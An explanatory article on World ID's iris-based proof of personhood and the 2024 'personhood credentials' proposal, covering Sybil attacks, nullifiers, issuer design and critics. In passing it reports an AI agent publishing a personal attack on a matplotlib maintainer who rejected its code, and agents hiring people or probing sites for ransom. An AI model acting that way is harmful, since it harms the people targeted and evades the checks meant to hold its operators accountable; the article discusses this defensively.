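# World ID and the 2024 proposal for personhood credentials

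## World ID and proof of personhood before August 2024

World ID is a digital identity system that lets people prove online, without giving a name, that they are human and have not signed up before. The company Tools for Humanity develops it, and its strongest form requires an iris scan. The wider project was called Worldcoin until October 2024 and is now called World. A personhood credential is a more general kind of digital credential, which shows that its holder is a real person who has received no other from the same issuer, without revealing who the person is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed them as an answer to AI systems that pass for people on the internet. World ID and the proposal address the same problem, which predates both. The paper's 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organizations. Sam Altman, the chief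 executive of OpenAI, had co-founded Tools for Humanity in 2019.

### One person, many accounts

Many online rules, such as one vote per person, two tickets per customer or a ban on a troublemaker, fail if one actor can pose as many separate users. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), studied the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers share work and guard against faulty members through redundancy, for instance by keeping several copies of the same file. The copies don't protect the file if one machine holds all of them under different names. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that the paper calls "extreme and unrealistic".

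That leaves designers with roughly two options. They can rely on an organization that everyone trusts to vouch that each user is distinct, or they can base the system on something that people actually have in equal amounts.

The usual defences do neither very well. A CAPTCHA, which asks a visitor to read distorted letters, tests only whether a human is present, and AI systems can now solve such puzzles. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would not limit each person to one account, since one person can solve many. Ford (2020) points out in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that phone numbers are easy to buy. So are internet addresses and credit card numbers. A selfie with a passport or driving licence comes closer, because the document belongs to one person. But it reveals far more than the website needs to know, and Adler and colleagues note that AI tools can fake the selfie and that fraudsters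 can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. Charging for accounts raises the cost of cheating, but it also shuts out poorer users and does little against abuse that pays well.

### Anonymous credentials and proof of personhood

Cryptographers had been working on the privacy half of this problem since the 1980s. In *Security Without Identification* (1985), Chaum warned of a "dossier society" in which computers would infer people's habits, whereabouts and associations from records of ordinary transactions. Chaum proposed a card-sized personal computer that would use a different pseudonym with each organisation. An organisation would issue a credential as an unforgeable digital signature on a pseudonym, and the card could then prove to others that its owner held the credential. In *Scientific American* in 1992, Chaum argued that a separate but verifiable pseudonym for every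 organisation would "make dossiers impossible". Such a credential is now called an anonymous credential. Its holder can prove one statement, such as that they are over 18, and reveal nothing else.

An anonymous credential does not by itself stop a Sybil attack, because somebody still has to make sure that nobody collects more than one. Blockchain communities worked on this problem. A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and anyone may join under any number of names, so its designers had to tie influence to something other than accounts. Proof of work ties it to computing power and proof of stake ties it to coins held, both of which favour the rich. In 2017 Maria Borge, Bryan Ford and others proposed "proof of personhood" as an alternative that gives each person an equal share of influence.

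Ford's preferred way of achieving it dates from a 2008 paper with Jacob Strauss and uses no biometrics. People gather in an enclosed space for a "pseudonym party", and at a set time the organisers shut the entrances. The attendees then leave one by one, and an organiser scans a single code from each. Afterwards the organisers publish the list of codes, and anyone who was watching can check that the list has no more codes than there were people. Nobody shows an identity document. The method works because a person can be in only one place at a time, so parties in different towns have to run simultaneously, and the tokens lapse at the next round.

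Ford judged pseudonym parties and rival schemes against four goals: proof of personhood should be inclusive, equal, secure and private. Biometric systems had proved that they could scale, with over a billion people enrolled in India, but they carried serious privacy and security risks and wrongly excluded some people. In networks where users vouch for one another, a cheat could gradually build up several identities by befriending groups of people who never meet. Ford concluded that linked pseudonym parties were the only plausible way to meet all four goals. However, Ford invented the parties and calls the analysis informal. The parties also have an inclusion problem, because everyone must turn up at the same hour. The objection to vouching is still strong, whether or not the parties would work.

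Others were more hopeful about vouching. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviewed a surge of blockchain protocols that replaced the central certifier with voting, vouching and interpretation by users. Divya Siddarth was later a primary author of the 2024 proposal, which avoided the term "proof of personhood" partly because systems under that name often aim for worldwide uniqueness.

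### Why Tools for Humanity built World ID

Altman, Alex Blania and Max Novendstern founded Tools for Humanity in 2019. According to TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now* (2025), Altman and Novendstern had already been discussing a global cryptocurrency when they approached Blania, who was doing research for a master's degree. Altman told Blania that smarter-than-human AI was inevitable, and that soon nobody could assume a human had written what they read online. Altman was also sure that cryptocurrency would matter and that a currency network needed many users to be worth anything. The plan for attracting them came from PayPal, which had spent about $70 million paying $10 each to new users and to the people who invited them. Worldcoin would give its own tokens to everyone who joined.

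Giving free money to each new account creates a strong incentive for Sybil attacks. So would a universal basic income, which Altman thought might become necessary once AI displaced workers, and which the network might one day pay out. Worldcoin publicly presented the project as both a reliable way to distinguish humans from AI and a possible path to an AI-funded basic income.

According to Worldcoin's white paper (2023), the protocol began as a way to tell whether a user had already claimed the free tokens without learning anything else about them. The company later opened it to other services. This may help explain why World ID is so strict about allowing each person only one ID worldwide, since a currency that gives tokens to every person loses money on each duplicate, while a forum trying to keep out bots could tolerate some.

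Worldcoin strengthened its privacy measures in response to criticism. In April 2022, it adopted Semaphore, a protocol from the developers of the Ethereum blockchain, to separate the iris registration from the user's wallet, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin adds layer of privacy to biometric cryptocurrency after disapproval*. Over two million people had enrolled by the time of the 2023 white paper.

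### Enrolment: from the eye to the list

A new user first installs an app, which generates a long random number called the user's secret, or private key. The app then computes a public key by applying a hash function to the secret. Neither step uses any data from the user's eyes. A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, but nobody can feasibly work out the input from the output.

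The user then visits an Orb, a metallic sphere with cameras inside, and shows it a code containing the public key on the phone's screen. The Orb uses several sensors to check that a living person is in front of it, photographs both irises and converts the pictures into iris codes. The photographs stay on the device unless the user agrees to share them.

An iris code is a string of 12,800 bits that captures the texture of the iris. Two photographs of one eye never match exactly, so an ordinary hash would be useless here, because a tiny change in the input would alter the whole output. The system looks for codes that are close enough instead. Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, set out the method. Each code comes with a mask marking the bits that an eyelash or other obstruction has spoiled. For any two codes the system computes

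distance = (usable bits that differ) / (bits usable in both codes)

and declares a match if the result falls below a threshold. To avoid missing a returning user, it repeats the comparison for 31 slightly rotated versions of the code and for both eyes, which makes 62 passes through the database for each enrolment.

The storage of those codes was the most sensitive part of the design. In 2023, according to Worldcoin's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, Tools for Humanity compared the codes on a server. On 15 May 2024 the Worldcoin Foundation, which oversees the protocol, announced that it had split the codes into secret shares held by several parties and deleted the old database. A single share reveals nothing about an iris, but the parties can jointly compute whether a new code matches an old one. Bloemen and colleagues, some of whom worked for the Foundation, described a three-party version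 fast enough for tens of millions of codes. With eight high-end graphics processors per party, it made 4.29 billion comparisons a second. Its privacy depends on a majority of the parties being honest and, in the version they built, on all of them following the protocol. Parties that pooled enough shares could reconstruct the codes, so the system still requires trust, though that trust is spread across several parties.

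If the iris code matches no earlier code, the service adds the user's public key to a list on the Ethereum blockchain. The list is a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that condenses millions of entries into one short number, the root, and allows a short proof that a given entry is on the list. The iris code does not go on the blockchain.

### Use: the proof and the nullifier

From then on, the user needs only the phone. When a website requests proof of personhood, the app produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is roughly that the user knows the secret behind one of the public keys on the list. The website can check the proof against the root of the tree but cannot tell which key is the user's.

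On its own this would let one person sign up a thousand times, each time as an anonymous somebody on the list. The proof therefore comes with a further number, the nullifier:

N = H(secret, service)

where H is a hash function and "service" is a label for the website. The zero-knowledge proof also guarantees that the app has computed N correctly from the secret of an enrolled user, so nobody can make up a fresh one.

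Suppose Amina uses World ID to join a forum that allows one account per person. Her phone computes H(Amina's secret, forum), and the forum stores the result, say 4c19. (Real nullifiers are far longer.) A week later she tries to open a second account. The inputs are the same, so the output is again 4c19, which the forum already has on record, and it rejects her. The forum can detect a repeat user this way without identifying her. If it bans her, the same check stops her from opening a new account.

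Amina also buys a ticket from a shop that sells one to each person. Her phone computes H(Amina's secret, shop) and gets e07b. The shop can now recognize her if she comes back for another ticket, just as the forum could. If the two companies merge their databases, they will have 4c19 in one and e07b in the other, each among thousands of similar numbers, with nothing to show that the two belong together. To check whether they match, the companies would have to run H on Amina's secret, which they do not have. Her public key would not help, since nobody can recover the secret from it. Worldcoin's developer page *Zero-knowledge proofs* promises that nullifiers stay unlinkable even if applications collude.

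The label can be narrower than a whole service. For example, a scheme that hands out a token every month can include the month in the label, so that each user gets a new nullifier each month and can claim again.

The guarantee covers only the nullifiers. If Amina gives the forum and the shop the same email address, they can use it to match her records. To build a proof, the app normally asks a server for the user's place in the tree, and that server can connect the public key with an internet address, which the white paper calls "a minor breach of privacy". A stolen secret would do more harm, because the thief could compute N for every service and work out which ones its owner had used. The proof also does not show that the person holding the phone is the one whose eyes the Orb scanned.

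### Buterin's assessment

Vitalik Buterin (2023), a co-founder of Ethereum, included that last gap among his concerns in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, an essay published on 24 July 2023, the day of Worldcoin's public launch. He thought proof of personhood was valuable in principle but identified four major risks in Worldcoin's version.

Buterin was fairly relaxed about privacy. He acknowledged that anyone who scans a person's eye could check whether that person has a World ID, and that an iris code might reveal sex, ethnicity or perhaps a medical condition, but he argued that street cameras collect much more. For those who wanted more protection, his essay's suggestions included dividing the database among several parties, which the Foundation announced ten months later. Accessibility looked like a harder problem because there were only a few hundred Orbs, compared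 with billions of smartphones.

Better software could not fix the problem of centralisation, because outsiders cannot verify that an Orb has no backdoors, and whoever controls a corrupt Orb can create any number of fake human identities. Buterin discussed regular audits of the devices and recommended making each ID traceable to the Orb that produced it, so that the community could cancel IDs from a corrupt Orb.

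Buterin worried less about fake eyes than about real people selling their IDs. Neither Worldcoin nor its rival Proof of Humanity was yet seeing many deepfake attacks, because it was cheaper for attackers to hire low-wage workers to sign up for them. Someone who had never heard of World ID might well hold up a stranger's code to the Orb for $30. Letting people enrol again and cancel their old ID would make a purchased ID much less dependable, but only once the system was widely known and Orbs were easy to reach. It would not stop people from renting out their IDs for a single vote. Governments could also force their citizens to enrol with keys that the state controls.

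The main alternative is the social graph, in which existing members vouch for new ones. Circles works this way, and BrightID has users verify one another on video calls. Proof of Humanity combines vouching with a biometric check. Applicants upload a video of themselves and pay a deposit, which they lose if a challenger shows that the video is false. Buterin rated the approaches as follows.

| | Biometrics on special hardware | Biometrics on ordinary devices | Social graph |
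|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Fairly high | Fairly low | Low |
| Accessibility | Medium | High | Fairly low |
| Robustness of decentralisation | Fairly low | Fairly high | Fairly high |
| Resistance to fake people | Medium | Low | High, if done well |

These are Buterin's informed judgements, not measurements. The eye scanner does not come last on privacy in the first row. Buterin's reason is that vouching exposes who knows whom and Proof of Humanity puts its members' faces on the public internet, while World ID publishes neither. The "if done well" in the bottom row is also important, because Buterin acknowledged that a wealthy and well-connected person could use those connections to obtain many IDs, which is close to Ford's objection.

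Buterin wanted to combine all three approaches, whereas Ford had favored one. Buterin thought checks on ordinary phones might resist AI fakes for only another year or two. A social graph that grew from a few hundred friends of the founders would miss whole regions of the world, but he thought one that started from tens of millions of people with biometric IDs "could actually work", and could play a larger role as its methods improved. In the meantime, he urged the community to demand outside audits and open code from the companies involved, and to build more alternatives of every kind.

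## What the 2024 paper proposed

In August 2024, thirteen months after Buterin assessed one system and asked for more of every kind, Adler and colleagues argued for the whole class, which they called "personhood credentials". They did not settle who should issue the credentials or how. Their paper is a policy argument with no experiment or prototype, and the companies in its scenarios are fictional. Shrey Jain of Microsoft, one of the three corresponding authors, explained the method on the Microsoft Research podcast *Abstracts* (2024). He said the team brought together people from digital identity, security, advocacy and AI policy, and tried to set out the idea and its trade-offs clearly. He added that empirical work was still needed to find out whether credentials would make anyone more confident online.

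### Why AI makes an old problem worse

Sockpuppets (accounts in the names of people who do not exist) and networks of bots are much older than capable AI. Adler and colleagues think the internet stayed usable despite them partly because deception took work. Somebody had to write the posts, run the accounts and rebuild the operation after each ban. The authors expected AI to remove that limit, for two reasons.

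One reason for the proposal is that AI accounts are getting hard to tell from people. The authors cite a study in which legislators replied to AI-drafted emails almost as often as to human ones, and cases where people used deepfakes to impersonate executives on video calls. They also expected AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to browse and post much as people do. Sites might at first spot such agents by their odd behaviour, but the authors doubted this would last. The other reason is cost. By 2024 fairly cheap models outperformed the best models of 2022. Anyone could also download open-weights models, whose developers publish the trained parameters and so can do little to monitor how people use them.

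The worry is that the two trends together could make thousands of convincing impostors as cheap as clumsy ones. Either trend alone would be less serious, because filters can catch cheap, clumsy bots, and an impostor who takes a week to prepare cannot fool many people at once.

It is less clear how far this had happened by 2024. The largest case in the paper dates from 2017, when bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. The episode shows that fake commenters can swamp a public consultation, but it is little evidence about AI, because the bots' methods were far cruder than what AI later made possible. The authors also acknowledge that nobody had a standard way to measure how many accounts on a platform were run by AI, so their warning that deception "could overwhelm the Internet"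 is a forecast. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) described a version in which many agents work together and imitate human social behaviour, but it too presented this as an emerging threat whose final impact was still open.

### Five existing defences

Adler and colleagues sort the tools already in use into five classes and find a fault in each.

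| Existing defence | Examples | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural filters | CAPTCHAs, detection of unusual browsing | Capable AI can imitate the behaviour |
| Economic barriers | Subscriptions, credit card checks | They exclude poorer users |
| Detection of AI content | Watermarks, records of a file's origin | Capable attackers can evade it |
| Checks of documents or appearance | Selfie with a driving licence, video call | AI can fake them, and they reveal too much |
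| Digital and hardware identifiers | Phone numbers, email addresses, security keys | One person can get many |

Policymakers had put money and attention into detecting AI content, but the authors saw problems with this approach beyond evasion. Someone who runs an open-weights model can sometimes delete the code that adds a watermark, but even a perfect detector would miss some deception. In one of the paper's examples, Alice runs a network of accounts and has an AI pick out real people's posts that suit her political agenda, which the accounts then repost. Humans wrote every post, so a detector would not flag them, even though the accounts make one person look like many. Detectors can also block honest people. In another example, Bob lost his fluent speech after an illness and now talks on the phone through an AI version of his own voice, and companies that screen out synthetic callers keep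 blocking him.

The case against behavioural filters is less clear-cut. Bots have long been able to send a CAPTCHA to a human worker to solve for a fraction of a cent, and the paper concedes that many sites use the puzzles only to make attacks unprofitable. An imperfect defence can still be worth having by that standard. Personhood credentials need to be judged the same way, since people can sell or lend them.

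### What AI could not do

The proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography, which the authors said it could not do. Tobin South, a co-author at MIT, said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that AIs "can't turn up at the DMV", the American office that issues driving licences. Forging a credential would mean solving mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, for which nobody knew an efficient method in 2024.

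Applicants don't always have to appear in person. A passport can serve as evidence because its holder must have gone through offline steps to get it. The credential is then only as reliable as the check on the passport. AI can fake a photograph of an identity card, but some identity documents carry a chip with signed data that a machine can verify.

The offline requirement also has a limitation, because an AI system that cannot appear in person may be able to pay someone who can. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, Renée DiResta, a primary author of the 2024 paper who still supports the idea, describes agents that hire people for physical tasks through a service called RentAHuman. The offline step stops an AI system from inventing people, but a separate rule has to limit each person it hires to one credential.

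### The two requirements

The design has three parties. An issuer checks the user and gives them a credential, which the user stores on a phone or other device. A service provider, such as a website or app, asks the user to prove that they hold one. Adler and colleagues set two requirements for such a system.

The first, which they call the credential limit, is that each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The issuer therefore needs an effective check at enrolment that the applicant has not had one before. It also needs to keep credentials from ending up with other people, either by making them expire or by regularly checking that the original holder still has them. Regular checks are hard to run without learning more about the holder, so the authors suggest that some issuers may prefer short expiry dates. In an interview study also titled *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma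 (2025) asked 23 people how they would want such a system to work, and participants suggested both time-limited credentials and periodic biometric checks.

The other requirement, unlinkable pseudonymity, means that a user appears at each service under a separate pseudonym. Neither the issuer nor the services can connect these pseudonyms through the credential, even if they pool their records. The authors break this down into three conditions:

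- At enrolment, the issuer stores as little identifying information as it can.
- In use, the service learns only that the user holds a valid credential or, with the user's permission, that they have not yet used it there.
- By default, the issuer does not learn when or where anyone uses a credential, and no service learns of its use elsewhere.

Zero-knowledge proofs and nullifiers, which World ID already used, are one way to meet the last two conditions.

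The requirements conflict when somebody loses a phone. An issuer that has kept no link between people and credentials cannot tell which credential to cancel. If it issues a replacement anyway, the person may end up with two. It can record which passport numbers have been used to enroll without recording which credential each person received, but that only catches repeat applicants. Backup codes help those who kept them. If credentials expire quickly, the old one soon lapses and the holder does not have to wait long for a new one. The paper accepts that some issuers may settle for an imperfect recovery process to protect privacy.

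### Three ways to check that an applicant is new

An issuer can base the enrolment check on identity documents, biometrics, vouching by existing members (which the paper calls a web of trust), or a combination of these.

Documents work as evidence if the state limits how many each person can get, so a passport is better evidence than a library card. Passports also follow a worldwide standard, so even a private issuer could base credentials on them. But about 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees in particular may struggle to obtain or keep a credential that depends on one. DiResta points out that many supposedly private systems of this kind still rely on the state to establish who is a real person.

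Biometrics reach more people, because nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint to scan. But the issuer has to process sensitive data on hardware that outsiders cannot easily inspect, and error rates may differ between demographic groups. Nobody can replace a compromised fingerprint, and manual work can wear fingerprints away. DiResta notes that failures of Aadhaar, India's national biometric system, have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations.

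A web of trust doesn't require identity documents or biometric scans. It can give good evidence that a person exists but much weaker evidence that the person hasn't already enrolled, which was also Ford's objection to vouching. Adler and colleagues think the versions most resistant to fraud may have to add biometrics, which could defeat the purpose of choosing a web of trust. DiResta calls webs of trust the most private of the approaches surveyed because no central body holds personal data, but Buterin had rated them lowest on privacy because they expose people's social ties.

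The 32 authors disagreed about which method was best and whether a system should cover the whole world or one region, so the paper endorses no particular method. A state could meet the paper's definition by offering one credential to each holder of a tax number, without using biometrics or claiming worldwide uniqueness. Leaving the method open keeps the proposal general, but it also means that the paper assumes an effective enrolment check without showing that any existing method provides one.

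### Why several issuers

The authors reach their preferred arrangement by rejecting two extremes. If people could get as many credentials as they liked, issuers would have little power and need little data, since they would only have to check that applicants were human. But a troll could return after every ban with a new credential. If a single issuer gave everyone only one, the limit would be as strict as possible, but anyone who distrusted that issuer would have to use it anyway or go without a credential. Losing a credential would also be more serious, because there would be nowhere else to get another. South told MIT News that in some countries it may be dangerous to visit the only place that issues credentials.

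Adler and colleagues therefore favour several issuers, each of which gives a person one credential. People can then hold more than one, but not an unlimited number. The cost to an attacker is easy to work out:

people needed = fake accounts / (issuers accepted × accounts per credential), rounded up

If a forum accepts credentials from three issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can hold three accounts. An attacker who wants 10,000 fake accounts would then need at least 3,334 cooperating people. With a single issuer, the attacker would need 10,000 people, and with no limit on credentials per person, one person would be enough. The authors argue that three credentials per person may not be ideal but are far better than 100. At 100 per person, the attacker would need only 100 people.

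The number of people needed depends on both the number of issuers and the number of accounts allowed per credential. Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI, another corresponding author, suggested on the Microsoft Research podcast that a social network might allow five accounts per person. If the forum allowed five accounts per credential and still accepted credentials from three issuers, one person could hold 15 accounts, and 667 people would be enough. If it set no limit per credential, the authors would expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts in bulk and pass them to bots.

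The sum also assumes that every issuer is honest and competent. An attacker who stole credentials would need fewer willing helpers, and one corrupt issuer could create any number of credentials. Adding issuers gives users more choice but also increases the chance that one is dishonest or incompetent. The authors suggest that a service could limit the damage by preferring issuers whose eligibility rules don't overlap, such as two states that each require residence. They also suggest that issuers relying on the same identity card could privately check whether an applicant had already used it with another issuer. But they leave each service provider to balance choice against risk, and if most services accept only one or two large issuers, users lose much of that choice. DiResta has since warned of a "personhood oligopoly".

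### Three uses, and what a credential cannot do

The first use the paper proposes for the credentials is to counter sockpuppets. Its example is Veritalk, an invented social network whose members are meant to be real people but anonymous. Veritalk could give each credential holder one verified account, then promote or label those accounts, or let members hide all the others. It would not have to ban AI accounts, many of which are harmless.

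The main benefit of the credentials against bot attacks is that services can enforce bans. Likeness Labs, an invented maker of video avatars, keeps suspending abusive users who return under new names. A credential would let the company turn them away, as the forum did with Amina. Other services could use the same check to limit each person to one free trial. Because the credential carries no name, Likeness Labs still could not tell whether an avatar shows the user's own face. It could only suspend impersonators after catching them.

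The third use is vouching for AI agents. On TradeHub, an invented marketplace, AI agents haggle for their owners, and some claim to represent people who may not exist. A credential would let an agent prove that a real person stood behind it. If the agent cheated, its owner could lose the ability to vouch for any agent for a while. An auction site could also detect that five bidding agents belonged to one person. The authors expect trustworthy owners to verify their agents voluntarily, after which an agent without a credential would look suspicious. That seems plausible. Nouran Soliman, a co-author at MIT, told MIT News that credentials can be optional, but this suspicion would make them only partly so.

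DiResta recounts how an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The agent's operator was hard to trace. If the site had required a personhood credential, it could have banned the operator along with the agent. But Shambaugh still would not have known whom to hold responsible. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that suing an agent's owner requires a name, which a personhood credential does not supply.

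A credential also cannot stop its holder from handing a verified account to an AI system, or show that a post is true. The authors reply that it still reduces the scale of deception. A romance scammer with one verified profile will find fewer victims than one with hundreds, and a false story will spread less without a crowd of fake accounts to repeat it. This answer is good where the harm depends on the number of accounts, as with fake majorities or floods of comments, but weaker where a single convincing account is enough to defraud somebody. The authors say a dating app that wanted to forbid AI ghostwriting altogether would have to look for signs such as a user who is online at all hours, but they expect AI to get better at evading such behavioural filters.

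### Risks and recommendations

Adler and colleagues name four areas of risk, which they drew from talks with security researchers, civil liberties groups and builders of identity systems. They describe the list as preliminary.

The first is equitable access. Services that require credentials could exclude people without them, and frequent checks could put off older users, whom AI scams often target. But some 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions, and they might find credentials easier to get than that.

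Free expression could suffer even if the cryptography works perfectly, because people may not believe that it does. Readers might dismiss unverified speech as disinformation, and a hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials. Websites could still track users by other means, such as their browsers.

The third concern in the paper is the power of issuers and large service providers. A ban that nobody can evade is useful against fraudsters, but it also shuts out people who broke an obscure rule by accident or who object to a bad one. The paper calls for audits, democratic oversight and perhaps a right to have an issuer delete one's data.

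The last area is robustness to attack and error. An issuer could secretly create false credentials for its own use, and users could steal or buy other people's. A dishonest website might tell visitors to upload a passport to "re-authenticate" a credential, and so collect the information the system was meant to protect.

The paper ends with five recommendations to governments, technologists and standards bodies. Three of them (A1 to A3) would make sense even without personhood credentials:

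- A1: Re-examine the standards for checking identity remotely. American guidance still suggested asking applicants on a video call to move their heads, which AI can now imitate.
- A2: Study how common deceptive accounts are and what effect they have. This would fill the gap in the authors' own case, although some platforms had been cutting researchers' access to data.
- A3: Set norms for AI agents online, perhaps with certificates similar to those that let a browser confirm it has reached the right website.

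The other two concern the credentials themselves:

- P1: Invest in developing and piloting them. The authors suggest building on driving licences and passports, and hiring testers to attack the systems. British Columbia was already issuing something similar.
- P2: Encourage their adoption. Websites could accept them where they now demand identity documents without needing a name, and governments could use them in public consultations.

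Adoption may be hardest on social media, where the credentials would be most needed to counter sockpuppets. In a survey by DiResta and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, over three-quarters of respondents were willing to use credentials with banks or health services, but only about a quarter were willing to use them on social media.

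## How the paper treats World ID, and the first objections

When Adler and colleagues published their proposal, World ID was by far the largest system that did something similar. Their paper mentions the project, then still called Worldcoin, only in six footnotes and the reference list.

### Six footnotes

| Footnote | What the authors write about World |
|---|---|
| 98, 149 | Several governments had investigated it or restricted its data collection, and some had since relented |
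| 99 | It is one of four prominent systems with a cryptocurrency attached |
| 114 | It is the largest proof-of-personhood system, with 6 million sign-ups by July 2024 |
| 123 | The company behind it shares a co-founder with OpenAI, and the paper does not endorse it |
| 147 | Publishing the Orb's schematics helps transparency but does not settle whether a device can be trusted |

The 6 million figure came from Worldcoin's own post on X. The next largest system in that footnote, Proof of Humanity, had about 17,000 members in 2022, so World was about 350 times its size. A reader might expect a paper that recommends piloting credentials to examine the one system that had already signed up millions of people.

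In the main text, the authors warn that "some existing PHC systems" (PHC is their abbreviation for personhood credential) come with cryptocurrency tokens, which may complicate the financial relationship between issuer and holder. In the footnote, they name Worldcoin, Idena, Proof of Humanity and BrightID, but say that judging whether these systems meet the two requirements is beyond the paper's scope. The wording is loose, since they call these systems PHC systems in the main text but acknowledge in the footnote that some may not qualify.

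Their choice of term also distances their proposal from World. They avoided "proof of personhood" because it is linked with worldwide uniqueness and because such systems often serve specific aims, such as handing out a cryptocurrency or votes in an online organisation. Their list of projects that align with the proposal omits World but includes web standards, the European Union's digital wallets and the Person Credential of British Columbia's provincial government, which they single out as "particularly relevant".

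The authors are most specific about the Orb. Published schematics let outsiders study the design and perhaps build their own devices, but people can't tell from a schematic whether the Orb in front of them matches it. The authors cite Buterin's *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* on hidden backdoors. Ordinary cameras aren't an easy alternative because they may be too crude to detect a fake eye. The authors are more favorable to the research behind World ID, citing the work of Bloemen and colleagues on splitting up iris codes as one of several proposals for reducing the risk of abuse.

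### The authors' ties to World

Three of the 32 authors, Adler, Hitzig and David Schnurr, worked at OpenAI. Altman was not an author, and the authors do not thank him in the acknowledgments. They thank Sandro Herbig of Tools for Humanity, in a separate sentence, "for his contributions to these ideas", including explanations of how proof-of-personhood systems work and what people tend to misunderstand about them. They list some 70 other people who gave feedback alphabetically, including Jay Stanley, whose criticism of digital driving licences, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, they also cite.

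A footnote to that sentence states that Altman co-founded both Tools for Humanity and OpenAI, and that the paper does not endorse World ID or any other system. The disclosure is clear but easy to miss because it comes after the recommendations, on a page that few people read.

The paper names the employer of Eddy Lazzarin, one of its primary authors, but does not disclose another tie, the employer's stake in World. Readers needed to know both to weigh the authors' interests. Lazzarin worked at a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm had joined a $115 million funding round for Worldcoin in May 2023, according to *Worldcoin*, an essay published in Citation Needed that July by Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry. In May 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Bain Capital Crypto together paid $135 million for World's tokens, as reported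 in The Block's *World raises $135 million via WLD token sale* (2025). The World Foundation called them two of the project's "earliest backers" in a statement quoted by FXStreet (2025).

If the aim was to promote World, though, the paper went about it strangely. Its authors prefer several issuers to a single worldwide one, warn about tokens and hold up a Canadian province as the relevant example. Sean McGregor, another primary author, told Freethink that governments "are a great place to start" because they have long experience of establishing who is human. Even a16z crypto's *On AI & personhood credentials* separated the proposal from proof of personhood, which it described as requiring a more global approach based on biometrics. (That is too narrow, since Idena and Ford's pseudonym parties use no biometrics.)

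Other authors had interests that favoured alternatives to iris scans. One of them, Manu Sporny, is the first-named author of the Verifiable Credentials standard, which the paper suggests as a possible foundation and which suits credentials based on passports or driving licences. The more plausible worry is that World would benefit indirectly. If websites began asking for proof of personhood, the company with 6 million people already signed up would be well placed to supply it, whatever the authors intended.

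### Reception in 2024

Much of the early praise came from participants. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that works on standards for digital credentials, called the paper important and urged its community to start building. It said it had contributed to the paper and that its field's standards were "ideally suited" to the requirements. Biometric Update's *DIF backs ‘Personhood Credentials’ to restore privacy to the net* pointed out that the foundation's executive director, Kim Hamilton Duffy, was an author. UL Research Institutes, where McGregor worked, compared the credentials to "lighthouses" in *Personhood Credentials May Improve Online Safety*. Such support shows that people who build identity systems took the idea seriously, but it isn't an outside assessment.

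Some journalists explained the proposal without mentioning World, as in The Decoder's *Humans might need a permission slip to use the internet soon*. Biometric Update likened it to Worldcoin's "proof of humanity" and to several other products. Williams (2024) connected the proposal more closely to Worldcoin in her MIT Technology Review article *How “personhood credentials” could help prove you’re a human online*. She presented Worldcoin and Idena as existing technical options, then listed the complaints against Worldcoin: deceptive marketing, collecting more personal data than it admitted, and failing to get meaningful consent. Regulators in Hong Kong and Spain had banned it that year. She concluded that the world still needed "fresh solutions".

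Those complaints concern one company's behaviour and would not count against a credential from British Columbia. They still matter to the proposal because any issuer that needs millions of users quickly may be tempted to recruit as Worldcoin did. Worldcoin paid people to enrol, and White's essay describes 2022 press investigations that found recruiters using questionable tactics in poor communities, where people did not always understand what they were agreeing to. The audits and oversight that Adler and colleagues call for would have to catch such practices.

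Williams also spoke to people outside the project about the credentials themselves. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, thought they were one of the most substantive answers so far to growing suspicion online. He doubted that platforms and governments would accept a standard they did not control, and said the system would have to be "universally adopted" to work. That seems too strong, because a single forum could use credentials to limit accounts if enough of its members had them. But few people would enrol for the sake of one forum, so early adopters would struggle to get enough members with credentials.

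Martin Tschammer, head of security at Synthesia, was more sceptical. His company makes AI video avatars, much like the paper's fictional Likeness Labs. He agreed that people need a way to prove they are human, but he feared the scheme would give large platforms still more say over "who can exist online", and he questioned whether governments could introduce it responsibly by 2030. Synthesia already required business customers to prove they were registered companies, banned those who broke its rules, and was looking at other ways to verify people. South, the co-author from MIT, told Williams that the team wanted to open a conversation and was not trying "to prescribe this to the world".

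### Who should bear the cost

The sharpest criticism of the paper was that it makes the public deal with problems AI companies caused. Chris Gilliard, who studies surveillance, told The Washington Post that many such schemes expect people to change their behaviour because companies have put chatbots into everything, "rather than the companies doing more to release products that are safe". Futurism's *CAPTCHAs Becoming Useless as AI Gets Smarter, Scientists Warn* quoted him and agreed, preferring that the companies watermark their models' output or develop ways to detect it.

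Adler and colleagues had already argued that watermarks and detectors would not be enough. In one example from their appendix, Alice sends AI agents to probe a website for weaknesses so that she can demand a ransom. The agents mostly click and fill in short forms, so they produce almost no text or images that the site could check for a watermark. Futurism conceded that neither watermarks nor detection was foolproof.

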